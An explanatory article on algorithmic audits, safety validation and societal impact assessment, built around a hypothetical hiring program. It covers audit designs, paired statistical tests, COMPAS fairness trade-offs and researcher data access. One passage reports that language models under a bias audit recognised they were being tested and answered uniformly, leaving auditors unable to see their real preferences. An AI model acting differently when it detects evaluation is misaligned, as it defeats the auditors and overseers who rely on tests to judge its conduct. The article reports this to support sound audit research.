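# Algorithmic audits, safety validation and societal impact assessment of AI systems

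## What an audit, a safety validation and an impact assessment each ask

Algorithmic audits, safety validation and societal impact assessment are three practices for checking AI systems that people already use or are about to use. An algorithmic audit examines an algorithmic system, or the organisation that runs it, against a stated criterion and ends in a finding. Safety validation gathers evidence that a system is acceptably safe in the conditions where people will use it. A societal impact assessment is a documented forecast of a system's effects on people and institutions, with measures to reduce the harm. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. In many of these systems, a training process, not a programmer, derived the decisive instructions from large amounts of data, so reading the code does not reveal how the system will treat a given person.

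### One program, three questions

A hypothetical supermarket chain receives 20,000 job applications a year. It buys a program from a vendor to score each application, and its recruiters look only at the top-scoring tenth or so.

An auditor checks whether a program meets a given rule. Suppose the rule is that the program must put women forward at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the program puts forward 1,200 of the men and 840 of the women, the rates are 12% and 8.4%. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the program fails the audit. This audit does not cover whether 80% is a sensible figure or whether the people at the top of the list are good at the job. If the rule were instead that the chain must tell every applicant that a program scored the application, the auditor would check the letters sent to applicants, and the same program might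 pass.

An engineer validating the program's safety must first define a serious failure. People can lose a livelihood over a bad score, so a serious failure can be defined here as a near-zero score for a well-qualified person for a reason unrelated to the job, such as a scanned page that the program cannot read. Suppose the chain will tolerate one such failure in 10,000 applications. The engineer then needs evidence from the program's operating conditions, meaning the range of inputs, users and environments that the safety claim covers. These include diplomas from abroad and phone photographs of paper forms, as well as the tidy files in the vendor's demonstration. The trial also has to be large, because a program that failed once in every 1,000 applications, ten times too often, would still get through a trial of 500 without a single failure about six times in ten.

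An impact assessment forecasts the wider effects on applicants, employers and the labour market. Applicants may learn to write for the program. Recruiters who see only the top tenth can't notice someone unusual further down. If most large employers in a region buy the same program, they will all turn away the same low-scoring applicants, and no single employer's records would show it. Human recruiters also misjudge people, so the forecast needs a comparison. Hasan, Brown and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, describe how they make this comparison for paying clients. For each type of harm, they multiply its size by its likelihood to get an expected risk, then do the same for the closest alternative without AI, such as hiring without the algorithm. They can still count a harm as significant when the AI's risk is lower, as with a self-driving car that hits fewer pedestrians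 than human drivers do but disproportionately hits people of colour.

All of that is prediction. Once the program has been running for a year, researchers can conduct an impact evaluation, which measures what the program changed compared with what would have happened without it.

### Criteria, assurance and who does the checking

Much of the vocabulary of auditing is older than AI. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of collecting objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. A criterion is the rule, threshold or claim against which the auditor judges, and it may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines,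 which in the hiring case could be the vendor, the supermarket chain or both. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion and reaches a finding of conformity or nonconformity. Because their time is limited, auditors generally rely on samples, and ISO says the confidence a conclusion deserves depends on how well they chose those samples.

Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that an assessment gives the people who rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models, says assurance depends on the audit's scope, the auditor's access and the methods. Two auditors may both report that the hiring program treats men and women alike. If one read the vendor's summary and the other reran the scores on the chain's own applications, the second report gives more assurance.

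Verification and validation come from software engineering, where people outside the field often take them for synonyms. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks whether the system is right for its actual use. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, put the difference as a pair of questions in the 1980s, which a UC Irvine lecture repeats: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Pezze and Young, in a textbook on software testing, explain why the second is harder. A good specification is precise enough that nobody can dispute whether the program meets it, while a judgement about what users actually need leaves room for ambiguity and disagreement. The hiring program might satisfy every line of its specification and still discard good candidates, because nobody thought to write a line about scanned pages. (Brundage and colleagues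 use "verification" more loosely, for confirming that any specific claim is true.)

Who does the work also matters. An organisation makes a first-party assessment of itself. A second-party assessment comes from a customer or a contractor working for the organisation, and a third-party assessment comes from an independent outsider. Sources disagree on how to classify the contractor. NIST, the US standards agency, generally defines the second party as the purchaser or user of a product, which would be the supermarket chain if it tried out the program before paying. ISO treats an audit as first-party even when the organisation hires a firm to conduct it on its behalf. Hasan and colleagues, who do such work themselves, call it second-party. Their label is more useful here because a paid adviser is neither a member of staff nor independent of the client.

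### The model, the system and the organisation

An assessor also has to decide what to examine. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the official definitions inconsistent, above all on the boundary between a model and a system. For today's neural networks, they propose a workable distinction in which a model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and the architecture that arranges them, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The European Union's AI Act similarly states in its preamble that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

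In the hiring case, the model turns the text of an application into a score. The system also includes the software that extracts text from files, the cut-off and the screen on which recruiters see the list. The organisation is the chain, whose managers decided that nobody reads the other nine-tenths of applications. A model that scores men and women alike doesn't help an applicant whose file the text extractor has garbled. Even a sound system can still do damage if the company lets no one overrule it.

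The distinction between a model and the system built on it also matters in law. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held the developers at fault, and not the makers of the underlying model, because components of the system had led the model to produce the material.

Most testing covers only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an assessor examines one part of a system, or a simplified version of the whole, and draws a conclusion about the entire system or the company. They add that a model can do harm without reaching a public product, since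 companies also use their models internally.

### Where the three practices come from

Algorithmic auditing has two very different origins. *Examining the Black Box*, a 2020 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the charity DataKind UK, traces one of them to the "audit studies" of social science. Researchers typically send employers job applications that are identical except for the name, then compare the replies by the gender or ethnicity that the names suggest. A consistent gap in the replies suggests that the name is the cause. The researchers need no permission and never see the employer's files. The other origin is the financial audit, in which an independent body officially examines an organisation's accounts. The auditor sees the organisation's own records, with its cooperation, and aims for a comprehensive check, though this may involve only sampling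 the records in each area, whereas the matched applications test for only one thing.

Safety validation grew out of the engineering of machines whose failure can kill people. Davis and colleagues trace dedicated audits of how an aircraft's components work together to the 1960s. They write that aviation expects these audits to have independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. As an example of these practices failing, they describe the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software and put it into service without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter the errors that followed.

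*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the safety validation of computer-controlled machines, such as self-driving cars, into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. For the hiring program, these would mean finding one good application that it wrongly rejects, finding the most common kind of wrongful rejection, and estimating how many wrongful rejections it will make in a year.

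Impact assessment comes from environmental regulation, where a developer studies the likely damage before building, and from similar procedures in human rights and data protection. The law often requires these assessments. Impact evaluation comes separately from the study of public policy, where researchers examine the effects of a new measure after it has been introduced.

### Two names for four approaches

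The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK wrote their report because policymakers were calling for "algorithm audits" and "algorithmic impact assessments" without agreeing on what either involved. They found that the two terms covered four approaches.

| Approach | Name it usually went by | When | Who typically does it | Applied to the hiring program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Algorithm audit | After deployment | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | Submit matched applications under men's and women's names and compare the scores |
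| Regulatory inspection | Algorithm audit | After deployment, possibly repeated | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | Check the program, its records and the recruiters' practice against data protection or equality law |
| Algorithmic risk assessment | Algorithmic impact assessment | Before deployment, possibly continuing | The people who build or commission the system | Forecast who might lose out, and plan remedies |
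| Algorithmic impact evaluation | Algorithmic impact assessment | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | Compare who got jobs before and after the chain bought the program |

The Ada Lovelace Institute judged that, of the four, only the bias audit had a fairly established method for algorithms at the time. It acknowledged that this method is narrow, because a bias audit tests one specific hypothesis. Finding that a program treats men and women alike, for example, doesn't show how it treats disabled applicants. A regulatory inspection covers far more, but it needs legal powers or the company's cooperation.

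The term "algorithmic risk assessment" is less common than the practice. The institute's own example is the Canadian government's procedure, but the government calls its questionnaire an "algorithmic impact assessment". It is plainer to use "impact assessment" for the forecast and "impact evaluation" for the later measurement.

Safety validation does not appear in the table. The institute wrote about decisions on benefits, criminal sentences and online content, while Corso and colleagues, in the same year, surveyed methods for testing cars and aircraft.

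### What people call an audit

The meaning of "audit" has not settled since. Hasan and colleagues require an audit to be independent and to end in a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. They call an evaluation that ends in a grade an "assurance", and one whose assessor works for the client an "assessment". *Audit Cards* (2025) applies the word "audit" to any formalised evaluation of a model or system by an organisation, including a company's evaluation of its own model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) keeps "audit" for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *Impact Matters!* (2026) adopts a broad definition of an audit as any independent assessment of a target against stated expectations, made for the sake of accountability by people inside or outside the organisation.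 The audit method it proposes is an outside review of an AI project's effects on sustainability and the public interest, close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute called an impact evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI audit" only for a rigorous third-party examination with deep access to non-public information.

Legislators have been no more consistent. New York City requires a "bias audit" from companies that use hiring algorithms. The EU AI Act audits that Davis and colleagues discuss cover quality management, or how a company runs its procedures. Hasan and colleagues include among their examples of audits a US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, that would require companies to carry out impact assessments. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a legal provision on audits may refer to either a self-assessment or a rigorous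 review by independent outsiders with access to the data.

A supermarket chain therefore learns very little from reading "audited" in the vendor's brochure. The vendor's staff may have filled in a questionnaire about possible harms, a consultant may have compared a few thousand scores, or an outside firm may have spent a month examining the vendor's records. The German Marshall Fund paper lists what a buyer would need to find out: who conducted the audit, what they examined, for what purpose, and by which methods and standards.

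## Auditing a system from outside by testing its outputs

A rejected job applicant, or a reporter following up a complaint, usually can't get the vendor's records. They may still have black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs but can't inspect its internals. They can learn a good deal this way by changing one detail of the input at a time and checking whether the output changes.

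### Five designs for an outside audit

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton et al., 2014) adapts the audit studies of social science to internet platforms and describes five designs. Its opening example is SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system. Travel agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, and the airline put one of its own flights first, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984 a US regulator required operators of reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and the weight of each.

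Disclosure of that kind permits a code audit, in which researchers read the algorithm. They can catch an explicit instruction to favour the owner's flights. They are much less likely to find discrimination, which is seldom contained in a single line of code and often appears only when the program runs on particular data. Reddit, a discussion site, had published much of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what some of it did. Reddit also kept one piece secret so that spammers could not use it to rig the votes.

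In a noninvasive user audit, researchers don't interact with the system themselves. They ask users what it showed them, or collect users' searches and results. This captures what real people receive, but researchers can't easily tell why they receive it. If poorer users get worse search results, the cause might be their income, their location or the words they typed. People also misremember, and many won't discuss their health or finances with a researcher. Browser add-ons that automatically record pages avoid the reliance on memory, but they don't solve the other problems.

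In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many requests and records the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix. Scraping is good for cataloguing what a system serves to the public. It involves no random assignment, so, like a survey, it provides only weak evidence about causes.

A sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users. Researchers choose the false users' traits and assign them at random, which makes the audit a real experiment. They can also study traits that few volunteers would disclose, such as HIV status. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues used this design in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, building online profiles that each suggested a particular demographic group. The drawbacks are the deception and the false data that researchers feed into someone else's system.

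A crowdsourced audit uses people instead of programs. Paid or volunteer testers carry out set tasks, such as running the same search from different countries, and save the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, largely because a human user is less likely than a script to break a platform's rules. However, it costs more, and testers who pretend to be someone else still put false data into the system.

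Language models have since made it easy to combine these designs. Developers sell access to their models through an interface for other programs, so a researcher can submit thousands of invented job applications in an afternoon and control everything in them. But this tests only the model. To test the supermarket chain's whole hiring system, including its text extractor and cut-off, an outsider would have to apply for the chain's jobs under invented names and wait for replies.

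### A paired test, worked through

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 applications and submits each one twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, with nothing else changed. The program treats both versions alike in 850 pairs. It puts forward only the man's version in 90 pairs and only the woman's in 60.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 150 pairs in which the two versions got different answers. If the program favoured neither sex overall, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss. The expected split would be 75 to 75, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 150, or about 6.1. The observed 90 is 15 above the expected figure, or 2.45 standard deviations. The test statistic is the square of that number, and there is a shorter way to calculate it:

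(90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 900 / 150 = 6.0

The corresponding p-value is about 0.014, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about once in 70 such trials. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it to correct for the counts being whole numbers. That gives 5.6 and a p-value of about 0.018.

Because only the names differed, the result is good evidence that the names caused the gap. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 5.4, so the effect could be trivial or substantial.

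The test leaves out the 850 pairs that got the same answer, and those matter for other standards. If the program put forward both versions in 100 of them, it chose 190 men and 160 women. The women's rate is then 84% of the men's, which passes the 80% rule. If it put forward both versions in only 20, the totals are 110 and 80, and the program fails at 73%. McNemar's statistic is 6.0 in both cases. (Which comparison ought to count is a dispute about the standard.)

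The 60 pairs that went the other way also need explaining. Perhaps particular names matter in ways that have little to do with sex, or perhaps the program gives varying answers to identical applications. The researcher could find out by submitting some applications twice under the same name.

A paired test also removes differences that exist among real applicants. If more women than men have a gap in their employment history, a program that marks down such gaps will hurt women more. The program could still pass a paired test, because both versions of each application have the same gap.

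### Two audits of language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview.

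The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names. It answered yes for only the White candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women.

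Two statistical precautions in this study apply to any paired test. Four pairs that share a job advertisement are not fully independent, so the researchers also calculated their margins of error by resampling whole advertisements. Anyone who tests 14 models at the usual 5% threshold can also expect an occasional false alarm. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0036. Two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant at that threshold. The invented result above, at 0.014, would also have missed it if it had been one of 14 tests.

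Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. Testing from outside can't confirm this. The panel also includes only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence for a claim about a whole generation.

A second audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found much less disparity between demographic groups. It used 40,726 requests to five models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, to check an earlier finding about charitable aid. In that earlier work, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In the new audit, each model rated the same profiles one at a time, made a yes-or-no decision on each, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant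 after correction for multiple tests. In the yes-or-no decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

A result like that is informative only if the test can detect bias, so the researchers planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less, which is the range in dispute. With extra data, the hiring results ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier study's, but the lending and triage results did not.

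The audit's design affected the results about as much as the candidates' names did. Models ranked the first-listed candidate 0.11 places higher on average, an effect at least as large as any demographic one, although the data did not establish that it was reliably larger. In another check, rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the racial gap, but the reversal disappeared once the researchers noticed that the Black and White names in that subset had been attached to different applications.

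The models also showed test awareness, meaning they recognised that someone was probably testing them. When four applications differed only in names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. This does not prove that they were hiding a preference, because they also tied every group that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that description only 2% of the time. An auditor who sends only otherwise identical applications side by side may therefore learn nothing about how a model ranks real ones.

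The two studies used different profiles and had only one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B, so their results are hard to compare directly. Vohra and Ravikiran started from 12 base profiles in each field, while the hiring study used thousands. In both studies, the researchers wrote the instructions they tested, and a vendor's instructions could produce different results.

### Terms of service, legal risk and moving targets

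The older housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually targets one company, which has good reason to resist. Many platforms' terms of service forbid automated collection of data, even from public pages, and Sandvig and colleagues noted in 2014 that some scholarly associations told researchers to obey such terms. One of the co-authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that criminalises unauthorised access to a computer. The Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which lowers the criminal risk, but a company can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

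Companies can also withdraw the tools that researchers depend on. X, formerly Twitter, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on its platforms, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

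Even when auditors have access to a system, it may change while they study it. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, describe content selected by algorithms as changeable and short-lived. A personalised page may never appear twice in the same form, so what one auditor sees is weak evidence of what anyone else sees. If the auditor submits all the men's applications in March and all the women's in April, a system update between the two batches could look like discrimination. Submitting the two applications in each pair at the same time avoids this, but the finding still applies only to the version tested.

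### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried to give outsiders a legal right to data through its Digital Services Act. The Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, about 45 million people. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group, as a search engine, in August 2026. Article 40 of the Act lets researchers obtain data to study "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children.

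*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data from a company. For public data, they apply directly to the company under Article 40(12). For internal data, they apply under Article 40(4) to a national regulator, which vets them and then requests the data on their behalf. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and commit to publishing the results free of charge.

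The second route could give auditors evidence that outside testing cannot, such as how a platform profiles its users or what its own experiments found. So far it has delivered very little. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, a Commission official said in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. Regulators had still approved no application by mid-September, according to Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, which contains notes on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. The notes describe several rounds of questions before a regulator considers approval. A study of several platforms needs a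 separate application for each, and most applications go to the Irish regulator because most of the companies have their European base in Ireland.

Researchers have also had trouble getting access to public data. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced a preliminary finding that both companies had failed to give researchers adequate access. A final decision against them could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. These obligations apply to very large platforms, so they don't help researchers audit the supermarket chain's hiring program.

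### Which audits led to change

The best-known outside audit of an AI product is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. The test set was 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No program's error rate was above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%. Unlike a paired test, the audit compared photographs of different people, which differ in many ways, so it could not show which features of the images caused the errors.

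Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji later repeated the test, in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), to see whether publicly naming the companies had made a difference. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. The rates for the same group were 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These results fit the idea that naming a company works, but they don't prove it, because the programs at Amazon and Kairos may also have been improving before they were tested.

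Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, examined what audits had led to by collecting 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and comparing them with audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultants and governments. The effects of academic audits were often unclear. Journalists' audits had the most impact and contributed to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. Campaign groups often got results through the courts. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an order stopping algorithm-determined cuts to disabled people's benefits in Idaho.

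Birhane, Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit is more likely to have an effect if it names a specific target and makes specific demands. They think this matters more than whether the auditor is an insider or an outsider. Their comparison is uneven, though, because they gathered hundreds of academic papers but chose two of the most prominent newsrooms to represent journalism, and because academic work can take years to show its influence. Even so, the record of those newsrooms points to a weakness in Article 40, because a reporter with no tie to a research organisation cannot apply for a platform's internal data.

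## Choosing the standard an audit applies

A program can pass one audit and fail another without either auditor making a mistake. In the paired test described earlier, the hiring program could favour men's names by more than chance would explain and still pass the 80% rule. The two tests apply different criteria, and further testing of the program would not show which criterion is right.

A dispute over whether a program called COMPAS was racially biased made this problem famous. Within months, researchers proved that no realistic program could have satisfied both sides.

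### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another offence. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a 2016 audit by ProPublica, a US news organisation. ProPublica's reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated every score of 5 or above as "higher risk".

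Four measures are needed to follow the argument. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffended. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the program had rated higher risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who did reoffend whom it had rated low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated higher risk who went on to reoffend. ProPublica's counts give these figures:

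| Measure | 3,696 Black defendants | 2,454 White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica focused on COMPAS's two error rates. COMPAS had rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk almost twice as often as White defendants who did not, and it had rated White defendants who did reoffend as lower risk far more often than Black defendants who did. Northpointe argued in response that the program was unbiased because a higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both races, roughly 60% of the time.

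Both sides of the COMPAS dispute counted the same mistakes. The tool wrongly rated 805 Black and 349 White defendants as higher risk. ProPublica divided these numbers by all the Black and White defendants who did not reoffend (1,795 and 1,488), which gives 45% and 23%. Dividing them by all those rated higher risk (2,174 and 854) gives 37% and 41%, so a higher-risk rating was wrong slightly more often for White defendants. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the first calculation, because it gives the chance of being rated higher risk anyway, while a judge interpreting a higher-risk rating cares about the second, because it gives the chance that the rating is wrong.

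The likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher-risk rating raises the odds of reoffending, is easy to confuse with the probability that a defendant with that rating will reoffend. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* relies on the ratio when it states that a White defendant rated higher-risk is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with the same rating, which its own counts contradict. The rating multiplied the odds by 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but Black defendants started from higher odds, and their odds were still slightly higher after the increase.

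Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the disparity grew, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as White ones to get a high score. Barenstein (2019) later made a more serious criticism in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, finding that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. This inflated the base rates and PPVs but had little effect on the FPR and FNR, so it doesn't explain the gap in error rates.

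### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out an equation that ties the four measures together. In a group of N people, the program correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) reoffenders and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR others. A PPV of 60% means 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. So:

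(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the program flags 300 of them. Because those 300 are 60% of all its flags, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The program flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the other 700 people, for an FPR of about 0.17. People who don't reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the program has the same PPV and FNR in both.

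Because the base rates in Broward County were 51% and 39%, a program with equal PPVs had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Equalising the error rates makes the PPVs unequal instead. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The PPV stayed at 59% for White defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so the same label no longer indicated a similar risk for both races. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) found, in data from the same county, that the trade-off between such fairness constraints and public safety can be large.

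A similar limit applies to scores that aren't reduced to a yes or no. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a program can meet three conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration within groups requires that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires reoffenders in both groups to have the same average score. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who don't reoffend.

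Algebra shows why the three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else, which two of the conditions require to be the same in both groups. The third, calibration, makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). If y is 1, then x is 0 and prediction is perfect. Otherwise p/(1 − p) equals x/(1 − y), which is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a program that nearly meets the three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

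Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without calibration, a judge has an incentive to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Without balanced errors, people who have done nothing to deserve it are harmed more in one group than in the other. Chouldechova connects this harm directly to the error rates. If a higher-risk label added ten months to a sentence, Broward County's gap of 21 percentage points in false positive rates would make the sentences of Black defendants who would not have reoffended about two months longer, on average, than those of their White counterparts. If the label brought help instead of punishment, the gap in false negative rates would be more worrying, because reoffenders whom the program missed would not get that help.

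### When the predicted quantity is the fault

All these measures treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides used new arrests to measure reoffending, but arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. An auditor who uses the wrong outcome can find a program fair by several measures and miss the harm it does.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The algorithm scored patients' risk from their insurance claims and did not use race. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th for the extra help. The researchers compared the scores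 of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records and later costs.

The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both races. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The hospital wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to find those who would cost the most. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attribute partly to barriers to care. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs.

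Counts of diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of health, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. However, laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

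To isolate the cause, the team trained three new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% ranked by the model that predicted total cost, 21.0% for the model that predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7% for the model that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Doctors' discretion did little to close the gap. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, hardly more than the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

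The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It and the researchers then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that could pick the least biased of the three outcomes from only 1,024 patients' records, though the method is limited to outcomes that have been recorded.

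The hiring program could have the same fault. *Fairness Accuracy Tradeoff Myth* gives the example of a model that predicts how closely a candidate resembles current employees, as a proxy for how good an employee the candidate would be. Such a model could have equal error rates for men and women and still reproduce the hiring habits of whoever chose the current staff.

### Criteria for systems that write free text

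If the supermarket chain replaced its scoring program with a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant for the recruiters, an auditor could not calculate an FPR, because a paragraph is neither a positive nor a negative prediction. The two 2026 audits of language models described earlier avoided this problem by asking for a yes or no, a rating or a ranking. Those answers are easy to count, but a model that treats names alike when it answers yes or no might still describe men as "brilliant" and women as "helpful". The audits also used invented candidates, who never start work, so the results could show how often a model favoured each group but not which rejections were mistakes.

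MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends auditing language models one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest. For each use, the auditor asks who could be harmed and how, then works out how to monitor for that harm. In the recruiters' paragraphs, one harmful error would be leaving out a qualification that the job requires. If reviewers found this error in 4% of paragraphs about men and 7% of those about women, the auditor would again have an error rate for each group, though only for this type of error.

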